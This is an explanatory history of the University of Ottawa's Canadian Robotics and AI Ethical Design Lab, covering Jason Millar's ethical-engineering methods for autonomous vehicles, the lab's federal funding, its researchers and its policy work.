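# The Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL): Founding and History

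## What is CRAiEDL, and what does it set out to do?

The Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL) is a small interdisciplinary research lab at the University of Ottawa. It studies the ethical problems that robots and AI systems raise, makes tools to help engineers handle those problems during design, and contributes to policy. Its director is Jason Millar, who trained and worked as an engineer before earning a doctorate in philosophy.

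The lab is in the Faculty of Engineering, where Millar is an associate professor in the School of Engineering Design and Teaching Innovation. According to the University of Ottawa's profile *Jason Millar*, he also has a cross-appointment in philosophy and is a faculty member of the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. The centre lists CRAiEDL among its labs.

Two streams of federal money support the work, both dating from 2019. The first is Millar's Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research professorship at a Canadian university. His is a Tier 2 chair, for emerging researchers with the potential to lead their field, and is funded by the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal agency for research in those disciplines. Ontario Tech University's *Ontario Tech researcher gearing up for second term as leading national expert* (2026) gives the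 value of another holder's renewal, that of the AI researcher Peter Lewis, as $500,000 for five years. The second is a grant to CRAiEDL itself from the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), which pays for research equipment and laboratories.

The University of Ottawa's web page *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab* describes the lab's purpose as research "connecting ethics, engineering practice, and policy". The lab examines the ethical and social issues raised by existing and emerging robotics and AI, and develops concepts, frameworks and tools for designing and deploying these systems responsibly. It also works with people and organisations in Canada and abroad on general and industry-specific policy.

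The tools are meant for students, start-ups, private companies and policymakers. That is a wide range for one small lab, since a first-year student and a transport regulator would presumably need different things. The page doesn't name any particular tool. It also lists Millar as an assistant professor, a rank he no longer holds, so the wording is probably some years old.

### Ethical engineering

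The tools are based on an idea that Millar calls ethical engineering, in which engineers would do ethical analysis themselves as a normal part of design work, alongside tasks such as calculating stopping distances. His interest in this began well before the lab. An older profile, the Ian R. Kerr Archive's *Jason Millar*, describes him building models to help designers anticipate problems caused by "socially awkward technology," by which he meant automated devices that fit badly into the lives of the people around them.

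Part of the difficulty is that engineers and ethicists mean different things by "safety," as Millar and the host, Elizabeth Dubois, discussed in an October 2026 podcast interview, PolCommTech's *Ethics, Engineering and AI* (2026). An engineer may therefore meet every listed safety requirement without considering harms such as misinformation or a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Millar's tunnel problem shows what he wants engineers to do about this. He described it in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), when he was teaching robot ethics at Carleton University, also in Ottawa, and developed it further in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (2016). Both came out before CRAiEDL existed, so the idea is Millar's own and not the lab's.

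A driverless car is carrying one passenger, Sarah, along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either go straight and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah.

Someone at the manufacturer has to decide how the car will behave long before the accident. The easiest choice is one rule for every car, such as braking hard and staying in the lane. To an engineer, this looks like any other technical decision.

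Millar argues that for Sarah the rule amounts to an end-of-life decision made on her behalf, in a case with no objectively right answer. The engineer knows far more than Sarah about sensors and tyres, but has no special knowledge of whether she ought to die for a stranger's child. Millar takes his standard from medicine, a field he knew from two internships in clinical bioethics. Patients with cancer decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether anyone should try to resuscitate them. Physicians commonly made such decisions for their patients well into the twentieth century, a practice that medical ethics now rejects as paternalism. Millar claims that a fixed rule in the car's software puts Sarah in the same position as the patients whose physicians decided for them.

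Millar has some evidence that the public would agree. The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that polls people online about robot design, asked participants about the tunnel problem, and 77% denied that engineers had the moral authority to decide it. But participants split almost evenly over whether the user or policymakers should decide. The poll therefore supports Millar's claim that the engineer should not decide alone better than it supports giving the decision to the driver. Millar also warns against deriving a design requirement directly from majority opinion.

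The engineer would instead start by noticing that the lane-keeping rule contains a moral decision, and asking whose decision it is. If it belongs to the driver, the engineer looks for a way to let the driver make it, which in practice would have to be a preference set before the trip. A very old driver might choose always to spare the child, while others might choose never to swerve. Millar does not want cars to ask about everything, since endless questions would hold back a technology that could reduce crashes overall. He proposes a proportional test, again modelled on healthcare, in which more serious possible harm to the user, including harm to the user's autonomy, calls for closer scrutiny and strengthens the case for asking. The 2016 tool is a twelve-section form that takes a design team through this reasoning. It lays out design options that leave more or less of the decision with the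 user, and the team writes down why it considers a given feature acceptable.

Other philosophers have criticized this answer. The robot ethicist Patrick Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, pointed out that adjustable ethics might shift responsibility for the outcome from a car's manufacturer to its users. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, compares personal settings, settings required by law, and no settings, and prefers the last. The medical analogy also has a weakness, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, whereas a driver who tells the car never to swerve has made a choice about the child's life.

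Another case in the 2016 paper avoids that last problem and makes the method look stronger. Jane has an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks her heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. She is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants the device turned off so that it will not shock her painfully in her last moments. Her physician refuses, arguing that switching it off would be a kind of assisted suicide. The design choice here is whether to include an off switch and who can use it. Millar uses the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology changes, whether or not they touch it. In this case they include Jane, her physician, the paramedics who may be called to her, and the partner who helped her decide to have the implant. An engineer who had listed these people at the start would have seen that the switch was a sensitive feature and could have planned for a request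 like Jane's.

The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had argued that a little training cannot equip an engineer to do what an ethicist learns over years, and that design teams should include an ethicist. Millar agrees that hard cases need an expert, but argues that many cases recur. Once ethicists have worked out how to think about off switches for implants, for example, they can write up the reasoning as a standard procedure, teach engineers to follow it, and mark the points at which to call for help. Hospitals already work this way because they have too few ethicists to sit in on every difficult decision. Millar accepts that engineers will let some bad features through, but thinks this is acceptable if experts can then spend their time on the worst risks.

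### From an idea to a procedure

There has been one small test of whether engineers can do this. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) reports on a four-hour workshop for 16 people from companies connected with automated vehicles, most of them engineers. The team had developed the method at Stanford University and a large technology firm, starting in 2017, so it too began outside the lab.

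The participants worked on a much more ordinary problem than the tunnel. A car is 100 feet from a pedestrian crossing on a road with a 25 mph limit. Someone is standing at the kerb, and there is a 20% chance that they will step out. What should the car do? Small groups first tried the problem with no guidance beyond the traffic law and some charts of stopping distances and injuries. Then they went through it again in steps:

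- They listed everyone with a stake in the design, directly or indirectly, and aimed for at least 20 entries.
- They picked three to five of these and wrote down what each wants (to get home, for instance) and values (mobility, legality).
- They described conflicts by completing a set sentence, "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". The pedestrian and the passenger both value mobility, and neither can have all of it.
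- They tried to resolve a conflict in one of three ways. A footbridge over the road dissolves it, since both parties then get what they want. A compromise gives each of them something, and a tradeoff satisfies one at the other's expense.
- They sketched a solution and presented it to the room.

The core of the method comes from value sensitive design, an established approach that traces a technology's ethical problems to the values of the people it affects. Millar and his co-authors thought it too open-ended for engineers, who want a process they can repeat reliably, so they added a fixed sequence of steps.

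Participants liked the workshop. Several said they could use parts of it at work, and one singled out the step of naming tensions, because in earlier projects the team had tended to favour one group without saying so. Participants found values harder to name than stakeholders, and nobody had a principled way to cut a long list of stakeholders down to three. The evidence for the workshop's effect is thin. The groups' lists grew a great deal between the first attempt and the second, but the researchers had asked for 20 names. The other evidence is mostly what participants said in a group interview the same day. Millar and colleagues conclude that the workshop built some capacity for ethics among engineers, which seems fair, though they did not test whether participants went on to design cars differently.

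### Do such tools change anything without enforcement?

That gap leads to the most serious objection to ethics tools for engineers, which is that a company may ignore the result even when an engineer completes every step perfectly. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll (2026) examines past disasters in which technology and organisations failed together, and finds that people knew the hazards well beforehand but did not act on them for reasons of social structure, politics and money. If that is the usual pattern, a tool that helps engineers see hazards adds little, because people usually know about them already. One of the workshop's participants said something similar about working life, that "generally people have to suppress their values" and go along with whoever is at the top.

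The best reply is that most of this is true, but rules can also fail for lack of a method for carrying them out. In the fall of 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, asked makers of automated vehicles to send it a letter showing how they had met fifteen design requirements. One of these was "ethical considerations", meaning conflicts among values. Apple supported a broad discussion of the subject. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies did not oppose the principle but objected that no engineering method existed for carrying it out. A year later the regulator dropped the requirement. Millar and colleagues present their framework as the missing method.

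The episode shows that companies can use "nobody knows how to do this" as an excuse, which a tested procedure would remove. It does not prove that a method would have saved the requirement, because the letters were voluntary and companies that would rather not discuss their ethics in public have an obvious motive for calling the task unclear. Millar had already suggested in 2016 how tools and rules might work together. A manufacturer could use a completed evaluation to demonstrate good design practice, an oversight body could check it in an audit, and an especially troubling result could prompt a change in policy. Kroll's own remedies are compatible with this, since they include making it possible to trace who was responsible for which requirement.

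The lab's policy work could matter more here than its place at the end of the mission statement suggests, because a lab that designs the procedure is well placed to tell a regulator what to ask for and what a conscientious answer would look like. Millar does not appear to think that tools are enough by themselves, since his 2026 interview with PolCommTech covered incentives, regulation and engineering culture. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was a natural place to attach such a duty, but it lapsed with the rest of Bill C-27 in early 2025.

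## How was the lab founded, and how is it tied to Millar's research chair?

Millar had worked out most of ethical engineering before he had a lab, so the story of CRAiEDL's founding begins with his own career.

### Millar's route to the Faculty of Engineering

Millar earned a degree in engineering physics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and then spent several years designing communications technology and aerospace electronics. He went back to university at Ottawa for bachelor's and master's degrees in philosophy. According to an older University of Ottawa profile, during those years he also worked on the SSHRC-funded project On the Identity Trail, which was about privacy in the digital age. He then returned to Queen's for a doctorate in applied ethics.

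In the spring of 2016, Millar joined Ottawa's law faculty as a postdoctoral fellow under Ian Kerr, who held a Canada Research Chair in ethics, law and technology. The University of Ottawa said they would spend two years on the ethics and regulation of "social robots", robots designed to engage people emotionally. Academic jobs in this area were just starting to appear. At about the same time, the law school in Windsor, Ontario, hired Kristen Thomasen, an Ottawa doctoral student, as an assistant professor in law, robotics and society. Ottawa's law faculty called the position the first of its kind in North America.

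Millar had left before the two years were up. The University of Ottawa (2018) announced on January 4 of that year that he had become an associate member of its Centre for Law, Technology and Society. At the time, he held a fellowship at Stanford University's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society "and Apple Inc.," so Apple is probably the large technology firm where he and his colleagues began developing their workshop method in 2017. He was still working closely with Kerr.

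The University of Ottawa's Faculty of Engineering then hired him as an assistant professor in its School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. The university's notice of the appointment is undated, but 2018 is by far the most likely year. Millar was still a postdoctoral fellow that January, and by December 6 he gave his affiliation as "University of Ottawa" in *Accountability in AI* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), a discussion paper for a G7 conference on AI. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society had 21 full-time professors in January 2018 and 22 when it welcomed Millar as a full member, which also fits a 2018 appointment. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an associate member of a University of Ottawa research centre might have used the university's name before joining the faculty.

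Before taking the post, he had co-written the G7 paper at the Canadian government's request, and had testified about the ethics of autonomous weapons to a United Nations meeting in Geneva and to the Senate of Canada. He had also written or co-written reports for Transport Canada, Health Canada and the federal privacy commissioner.

Millar's new title was Assistant Professor in the Ethical Engineering of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, and the Canada Research Chair he received in 2019 is named for the same subject. Universities nominate people for these chairs, so the University of Ottawa seems to have recruited him with the chair in mind.

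### The chair, June 2019

On June 14, 2019, the Government of Canada (2019) announced 346 new and renewed Canada Research Chairs at 52 universities, the results of its spring and fall 2018 competitions. Three days later, the University of Ottawa (2019) announced Millar's Tier 2 chair. If his chair was one of these, as the timing suggests, the university must have nominated him within about a year of hiring him.

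The University of Ottawa set out three objectives for the chair:

- Millar and his team would investigate emerging ethical issues in robotics and AI, so that engineers and policymakers could make better-informed decisions.
- They would involve engineers in research on practical design methods that take ethics into account.
- They would study policy that is ethically sound and also supports innovation.

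These objectives closely match the lab's stated purpose of connecting ethics, engineering practice and policy, and come in the same order, so the lab's mission statement in effect summarizes the chair's research programme.

The university justified the chair partly on commercial grounds. It cited a forecast that the world market for robotics and AI would reach $230 billion by 2022, and argued that Canada, which was investing heavily, urgently needed research on the ethics of these technologies. It mentioned Millar's "interdisciplinary research team" but not a lab. Queen's University repeated the three objectives when it congratulated Millar, its former student, and did not mention a lab either.

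### The equipment grant, August 2019

The lab's name appeared two months later. On August 12, 2019, a date given in the University of Waterloo's *$2.9 million awarded to Waterloo researchers for infrastructure* (2019), the federal science minister announced more than $61 million for research equipment and laboratories. The money came from the CFI's John R. Evans Leaders Fund, a programme that helps universities equip researchers they want to attract or keep. The full list of 261 projects is in the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Government of Canada invests in cutting-edge tools for universities*, and the University of Ottawa had four of them:

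| Project | CFI contribution |
|---|---|
| Sustainable chemical manufacturing | $251,547 |
| Neuromuscular genomics and health research | $200,472 |
| Checking that autonomous software works as intended | $100,080 |
| CRAiEDL (listed under its full name) | $39,390 |
| Total | $591,489 |

Only four of the 261 projects received less than CRAiEDL, and the average award across the country was about $180,000. The lab's small award is not surprising, since its workshop for automated-vehicle engineers needed little more than a room and some charts, whereas a genomics laboratory needs expensive instruments. The CFI did not publish a breakdown of what CRAiEDL planned to buy.

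The grant covered only part of the cost. The CFI pays up to 40% of a project's eligible infrastructure costs, and the university must raise the rest, typically from the province and from other public, private and non-profit organisations (Canada Foundation for Innovation, 2024). Carleton University's *John R. Evans Leaders Fund*, a guide for researchers at another Ontario university, names the Ontario Research Fund as the provincial partner.

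If the same 40% ceiling applied in 2019, the lab's equipment and space cost at least about $98,500 ($39,390 divided by 0.4), of which at least $59,000 came from sources other than the CFI. If the CFI paid only 30% of the cost, for example, the total would have been about $131,000. These figures are inferred from the funding rules, since neither the university nor the CFI appears to have published a total budget.

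The CFI also helps with running costs, adding 30% of what it contributes for equipment. This rule must have applied in 2019, because the operating money in that year's announcement, $14,128,806, is 30% of the $47,096,019 for infrastructure. CRAiEDL's share of the operating money would have been about $11,800.

The size of the grant might also indicate, though only weakly, that Ottawa submitted an engineering faculty's lab as a social science or humanities project. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *John R. Evans Leaders Fund* currently limits requests for $75,000 or less to the social sciences, humanities and arts, or to small institutions. Such a submission would fit with SSHRC's funding of the chair. But in the same 2019 round the University of Calgary received $74,900 for research on brain tumours, so either the rule was different then or the CFI sometimes awarded less than a university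 had asked for.

### Did the grant come with the chair?

The lab and Millar's chair were not necessarily funded together, because a university can request equipment from the CFI in two ways. It can make the request when it nominates someone for a Canada Research Chair, in which case the CFI's approval depends on the person getting the chair. It can also submit a stand-alone proposal, which the CFI considers separately.

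The lab's money seems to have come from a stand-alone grant rather than one attached to Millar's chair. When the government announced the new chairs in June 2019, the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI) published a separate list of the accompanying equipment grants, *Canada Research Chairs receive a more than $4 million boost for infrastructure*. The list covers 30 chairholders at 18 universities, but does not include Millar or the University of Ottawa. The CFI's August list marks projects linked to certain other research grants with an asterisk, and CRAiEDL does not have one.

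The lab probably did not depend on the chair for its original equipment. Two federal programmes made separate decisions within about two months of each other, and the CFI could in principle have paid for the lab even if Millar had not become a chairholder.

The stand-alone route also suggests when the planning began. That stream now has three deadlines a year, in February, June and October. If the calendar was similar in 2019, a project announced in mid-August had probably met the February deadline or an earlier one. In that case, the university would have been planning the lab before the result of the chair competition was announced.

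### When did the lab begin?

The August 2019 grant is the earliest dated record of CRAiEDL by name, and the university does not appear to have published the day the lab was founded. A reasonable founding year is 2019, if "founding" means the year the lab received its first known funding.

It is harder to establish when people started working there. According to Carleton's guide, a Leaders Fund project can start up to six months before the university submits its proposal, and it ends only when all the equipment is bought, installed and ready to use. Some of CRAiEDL's equipment could therefore have been in place before the minister's announcement, or arrived well after it. The grant shows that the university had a named project and money for it, but not that the lab was open and had researchers working in it.

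### The renewal of the chair

The University of Ottawa later announced a second term for Millar's chair. It did not date the announcement or specify the term, but it called Millar an associate professor, a rank he has held only since May 1, 2023, according to the university's *Dr. Jason Millar receives tenure* (2023). The renewal must therefore have come after that date. Tier 2 chairs last five years, so a first term that began in 2019 would have ended in about 2024, and the second would run until about 2029.

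The three areas of research are the same as in 2019, but their aims have become more practical. In 2019 Millar's team planned to involve engineers in research on design practices. In the second term it plans to develop "highly practical" frameworks, tools and methods. The team had also planned to research policy that supports innovation, and now it plans to develop policy and policy tools itself, with responsible governance as an explicit goal alongside innovation. The first objective has changed least, but it now covers "ongoing" ethical issues as well as emerging ones, which seems sensible because driverless cars are already on the road.

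The university's reasons for the research have also changed. It no longer cites the market forecast, and now points to automated vehicles, automated weapons and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and to their effects on the balance of power between citizens, companies and states. This change may mean little, because a university press office may have written both announcements, and public opinion about AI had changed a great deal between them. However, the new objectives are easier to check than the old ones, because an outsider can more easily find out whether a lab has produced a usable tool than whether it has "engaged" engineers.

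The other change is that the plan for the chair's second term gives CRAiEDL a definite role, which is to "house and train" a team of researchers and students from different disciplines. Training is central to Millar's approach, which relies on engineers to handle routine ethical questions. A lab where engineering and philosophy students work on the same design problem could be a good place to learn this, and the students would later apply what they learned at companies the lab may never work with.

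### Dependence on one chairholder

The University of Ottawa describes CRAiEDL as "built around" the chair. The original equipment money probably came separately, so the lab depends on the chair mainly for people, continuing income and direction. Infrastructure grants do not pay for a research programme, and the chair provides $100,000 a year, about two and a half times the CFI's total contribution to the lab's equipment.

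The tie to Millar's chair has advantages for a small lab. Five years of predictable funding gives it time to develop a method, try it with working engineers and revise it. The lab also has a director trained in both of the fields it is trying to join, which few universities could easily arrange by committee.

However, the arrangement is fragile because a Tier 2 chair can be renewed only once, according to Education News Canada (2025). Millar's should therefore end in about 2029 unless he moves to a Tier 1 chair, the senior class. The lab could continue without the chair. Millar has a tenured post, and the CFI awarded its grant to the university, so the equipment would presumably stay there. But the lab would have to replace the chair's income, most likely with project grants, which tend to make a small group shape its research around whatever funders want that year.

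Millar's departure would be a bigger problem. The university could look for a successor with a background in both engineering and ethics, or the Centre for Law, Technology and Society could take over the lab's work. The centre is strong in law and policy, but CRAiEDL's work is distinctive for what it offers engineers. The university does not appear to have said publicly what would happen to the lab in either case.

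## Who has worked in the lab, with whom, and what has it done since 2019?

CRAiEDL has stayed small. The only people known to have worked there besides Millar are the doctoral students Sophie Le Page and Talia Cameron and the postdoctoral fellow Jennie Day, though there may well have been others. The University of Ottawa's page about the lab lists only Millar under "Team", but the university describes Le Page and Cameron elsewhere as lab researchers, so the page doesn't reliably show the lab's size.

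### Sophie Le Page's trustworthiness toolkit

Le Page studied software engineering and then took a master's degree in computer science, specialising in applied AI, before turning to ethics. According to an undated University of Ottawa profile, *Sophie Le Page*, she is a PhD candidate in digital transformation and innovation under Millar's supervision. She is developing a toolkit to help engineers apply broad ethical principles in their work, with an emphasis on trustworthiness in autonomous vehicles.

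Trustworthiness is a hard principle to build to, even though nobody objects to it, because engineers can't test a car for it the way they test the brakes. It also differs from trust. Passengers might trust an untrustworthy car because it has a smooth ride and a calm voice, and a trustworthy car might alarm them by braking for something they haven't seen.

A toolkit would have to help a design team turn the word "trustworthy" into requirements the team can check. As a hypothetical example, a team might decide that passengers in a trustworthy car should always know its limits. It could then require the car to warn them at least ten seconds before it reaches conditions it can't handle, and test drivers could check whether it does. The team would still have to ask who else needs to rely on the car, since a pedestrian won't see a warning on the dashboard.

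Le Page does not appear to have published the toolkit or a study of engineers using it. Her profile mentions papers at international conferences but gives no titles, and some of them may come from her earlier work in computer science. The university now lists her among the centre's alumni but still calls her a PhD candidate, so it is unclear whether she finished the degree.

She held a SSHRC Bombardier Doctoral Scholarship, a federal award named after the inventor Joseph-Armand Bombardier. She also held a University of Ottawa scholarship for training in knowledge mobilization, which means getting research to the people who could use it.

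### The published method closest to hers

The published work closest to Le Page's is the pedestrian-crossing workshop that Millar and colleagues reported in 2020. The workshop started with people and worked toward their values, whereas Le Page starts with a value and has to reach a requirement. But both methods depend on engineers being able to apply abstract terms, and the way Millar's team developed its method shows how much trial and error that takes.

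The team ran seven trial workshops between the fall of 2017 and the summer of 2018, five with groups at the large technology firm and two with students and industry groups at Stanford. Participants had trouble with the idea of a value, so the team began asking for "goals and values", which let people start from something concrete such as crossing the street. The team also noticed that discussions went better when colleagues sat apart, so in the final workshop it separated people from the same company and left employers and job titles off the name tags. One participant said she still caught herself trying to work out people's affiliations, because she would normally leave some of the thinking to whoever seemed to be the expert.

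Two of the researchers analysed the closing discussion by separately marking recurring ideas in the transcripts. They agreed on five themes, coded the transcripts again independently, and then settled their disagreements. This guards against one person's bias, but not against a bias shared by the whole team, which had designed the method and run the workshop. All 16 participants came from affiliates of the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford, which helped to fund the study. People willing to spend four hours at an ethics workshop for two meals and a $25 gift card are probably more receptive to the idea than the average engineer.

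The participants' complaints are perhaps the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a successor. They wanted a rule for narrowing the list of stakeholders and more examples of how a compromise differs from a tradeoff. Another participant wanted to ask which values might change once driverless cars were common. The team had left the choice of stakeholders open so that groups would not simply pick the obvious people, and argued that making uncomfortable decisions was good practice. Leaving the choice open seems right for a training exercise, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to explain to her manager, or to a court, why she left cyclists off the list.

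Millar and his co-authors said they would address the feedback in a later version, but they do not appear to have published one. Le Page's toolkit would be a natural place for it.

The 2020 paper is at best partly the lab's work, since it doesn't mention CRAiEDL and the trials ended about a year before the lab received its equipment grant.

### Talia Cameron and the lab's policy work

Cameron is a PhD candidate in philosophy at Ottawa who works on AI and environmental ethics. She studies how AI influences behaviour that affects the environment, as a travel assistant might if it always suggested flying. Ingenuity Labs' *ADVENTOR Trainees* lists her as CRAiEDL's Policy Research Lead, supervised by Millar and Matthew Pan. Ingenuity Labs is a robotics and AI research institute at Queen's University, and the other two ADVENTOR trainees listed are robotics engineers.

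Before working on policy at the lab, she spent three work terms at the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the government agency that regulates Canada's banks and insurers. She helped write the agency's internal AI policies and training.

She has led at least two policy projects at CRAiEDL, according to the University of Ottawa's *AI and Robotics* (2026). In one, the lab gave the Treasury Board Secretariat feedback on updates to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal departments to assess an automated system before using it to make decisions about people. The requirements get stricter as the possible harm increases. In the other, the lab responded to the "National Sprint", an October 2025 public consultation on a new national AI strategy.

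The directive fits the lab's expertise better than the strategy consultation does. Its central tool is a questionnaire that officials complete before automating a decision, and its sliding scale resembles the proportional test Millar proposed for driverless cars in 2016. Millar had already watched engineers struggle with a structured ethics exercise, and could reasonably advise on where officials would get stuck or tick boxes without thinking. The strategy consultation was so broad that one small lab's answer would be hard to trace in the result.

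The lab doesn't seem to have published either submission, so readers can't check what it recommended or whether the government took any of the advice. The two projects show that by early 2026 policy had become a regular part of the lab's work and a student was leading it.

On February 11, 2026, Millar and Cameron spoke at an event on the coming strategy, held by the university's Institute for Science, Society and Policy. Millar leads the institute's research cluster on robotics and AI. One topic was how to involve university students in national AI policymaking, which Cameron had experience with. After Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, released the strategy as "AI for All", the University of Ottawa listed Millar, as the lab's director, among experts journalists could call.

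### Scotiabank and the AI + Society Initiative

The lab's best-documented collaboration is with another University of Ottawa group, the AI + Society Initiative. In 2020, Scotiabank gave the new initiative $750,000 over four years, as reported in 3BL Media's *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation*. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau led the initiative within the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, which he directed. Millar joined the research team to study the ethics of driverless cars and planned to work with industry on ethical frameworks.

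That report mentions Millar but not CRAiEDL, though the lab had a part in the initiative. The bank's money was to pay for two postdoctoral fellowships, one on AI and inclusion. The university's advertisement for that post, reproduced in the Islamic Law Blog's *Call for Applications* (2020), offered supervision by scholars from CRAiEDL and the eQuality Project, a University of Ottawa group that studies young people's lives online.

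The advertisement suggested three topics. Two, young people's understanding of AI and the use of AI in bail, sentencing and parole, had no obvious connection with engineering design. The third seems very close to the subject of Le Page's doctorate. For this topic, the fellow would find ways to turn broad ethical principles into concrete engineering requirements, build those requirements into real AI systems, and check that they had worked. The last two steps go well beyond the 2020 workshop, which ended with a sketch and a presentation to the room.

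Rachana Devkota held the fellowship from 2020 to 2022, according to the University of Ottawa. This evidence is not enough to count her as a member of CRAiEDL, because her supervisors could have come mainly from the eQuality Project and her topic is not recorded. The university's *Job posting*, a later advertisement for a research fellow, explicitly allowed this flexibility by offering work with the law professor Jane Bailey, Valerie Steeves "and/or" Millar, alongside both teams.

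In a list from 2024 or later, the university describes Jennie Day as a postdoctoral fellow at CRAiEDL and an affiliate of the initiative. The list doesn't identify her project or who paid her.

It is unclear how much, if any, of Scotiabank's money reached the lab. The fellowship's advertised salary was $45,000 a year plus benefits, so two years would have cost at least $90,000, more than twice what the CFI gave CRAiEDL for equipment. People are the main expense for a lab of this kind, and much of the money for them comes through scholarships and fellowships that belong to the person or to another programme.

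| Funder, other than the CFI | What it supported | Connection with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| SSHRC | Millar's chair, Le Page's doctorate and part of the 2020 workshop study | Direct for the chair and Le Page; the workshop method predates the lab |
| University of Ottawa | Le Page's training in knowledge mobilization | Through a lab member |
| Scotiabank | The AI + Society Initiative | The lab offered supervision; no payment to it is recorded |
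| Two Stanford centres, for automotive research and for ethics in society | The 2020 workshop study | None shown |
| Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) | Acknowledged by the ADVENTOR programme | Through Cameron's place as a trainee |

Outside Ottawa, the lab's clearest link is with Queen's. Ingenuity Labs lists Millar as an External Affiliate Member, but this kind of affiliation is personal. Cameron's traineeship is better evidence of shared work because it gives a CRAiEDL researcher a place in a robotics programme and a second supervisor, though it is not a partnership between the two labs.

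### Millar's post and the lab's teaching

Millar received tenure in May 2023. This mattered to the lab because its director now had a permanent job that would outlast his chair.

He has also changed schools within the Faculty of Engineering. The University of Ottawa listed him in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science when it announced his tenure, and in October 2026 he introduced himself to PolCommTech as a professor in the School of Engineering Design and Teaching Innovation. The date of the move is uncertain because the university has kept reusing an old biography. His current university profile names the new school in its heading and the old one in its text. An older profile already lists him as an assistant professor in the new school, which might mean that he moved before his promotion or that someone updated only part of the page.

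The new school suits the lab. Le Page is a doctoral candidate there, and a method for making design decisions probably fits better with people who teach design than with specialists in circuits and software.

The faculty also offers a graduate course on a subject similar to the lab's, Ethics for Design, AI and Robotics. Akbari (2024), in *Projects in Ethics for Design, Robotics, and AI*, describes taking a course of that name in the fall of 2024. The faculty has since advertised for a part-time professor to teach it online in the winter of 2027 (University of Ottawa, *APTPUO-Winter 2027-DTO5310 (ONLINE)*). The similarity doesn't establish that Millar or the lab created the course or has taught it. The only teaching that can be tied to CRAiEDL with confidence is the supervision of its own researchers.

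### From driverless cars to chatbots

In 2020 nearly all the work connected with the lab was about vehicles. Millar's published workshop dealt with a car at a crossing, his part in the Scotiabank initiative dealt with driverless cars, and Le Page's toolkit was for autonomous vehicles.

The lab's subjects have since become more varied. In 2023, Millar discussed the ethics of using tools like ChatGPT in charitable and other socially minded work on Ampersand's podcast *The Age of AI with Kat Zhou and Dr. Jason Millar*. Cameron then extended the lab's work to climate ethics and the government's use of automated decisions. In his October 2026 interview, Millar discussed chatbots and users' emotional dependence on them, and argued that policymakers should not assume engineers will get such things right.

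Some of this reflects what interviewers wanted to ask about, and emotional dependence is related to the social robots that Millar was studying in 2016. Vehicles still come first among the research topics in his university profile. The plan for his renewed chair includes agentic AI, but the lab doesn't appear to have published anything on it yet.

It is unclear how well the lab's methods would carry over to chatbots. The crossing is a small, closed problem, with a known speed, a known distance and one person who may step out. A chatbot has no equivalent situation. The same system might help one person with a tax form and be another's only company, so a list of everyone it affects could go on almost indefinitely, and narrowing it would be much harder than in the workshop.

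The exercise of naming conflicts might transfer better. A team could write, for example, that the company's interest in long conversations conflicts with a lonely user's interest in having friends, because time spent on one leaves less for the other. That claim is specific enough to argue about. The team could then consider whether the chatbot should suggest a break after an hour, and whether the company would accept the lost usage.

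### Has anyone adopted the tools?

No company, regulator or engineering school seems to have publicly reported using a CRAiEDL tool, and no outside group appears to have evaluated one. Firms rarely announce which design methods their teams follow, so some may use the tools privately. The technology firm that hosted five of the trial workshops was evidently interested, but Millar and colleagues don't report whether its engineers kept using the method.

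The lack of testing is common in this field. In 2020, Millar and his co-authors looked at comparable toolkits, including ones from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and the Open Roboethics group, and knew of no study of engineers using them. Their own workshop was therefore unusual in having working engineers try a method.

A small lab could run a better test. Several teams of engineering students could work on the same design problem for the same amount of time, half of them with the toolkit and half with only an instruction to think about ethics. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used the toolkit would compare the requirements each team had written. This would separate the effect of the toolkit from the effect of being asked to think about ethics for an afternoon, though it would not show what engineers do under commercial pressure.
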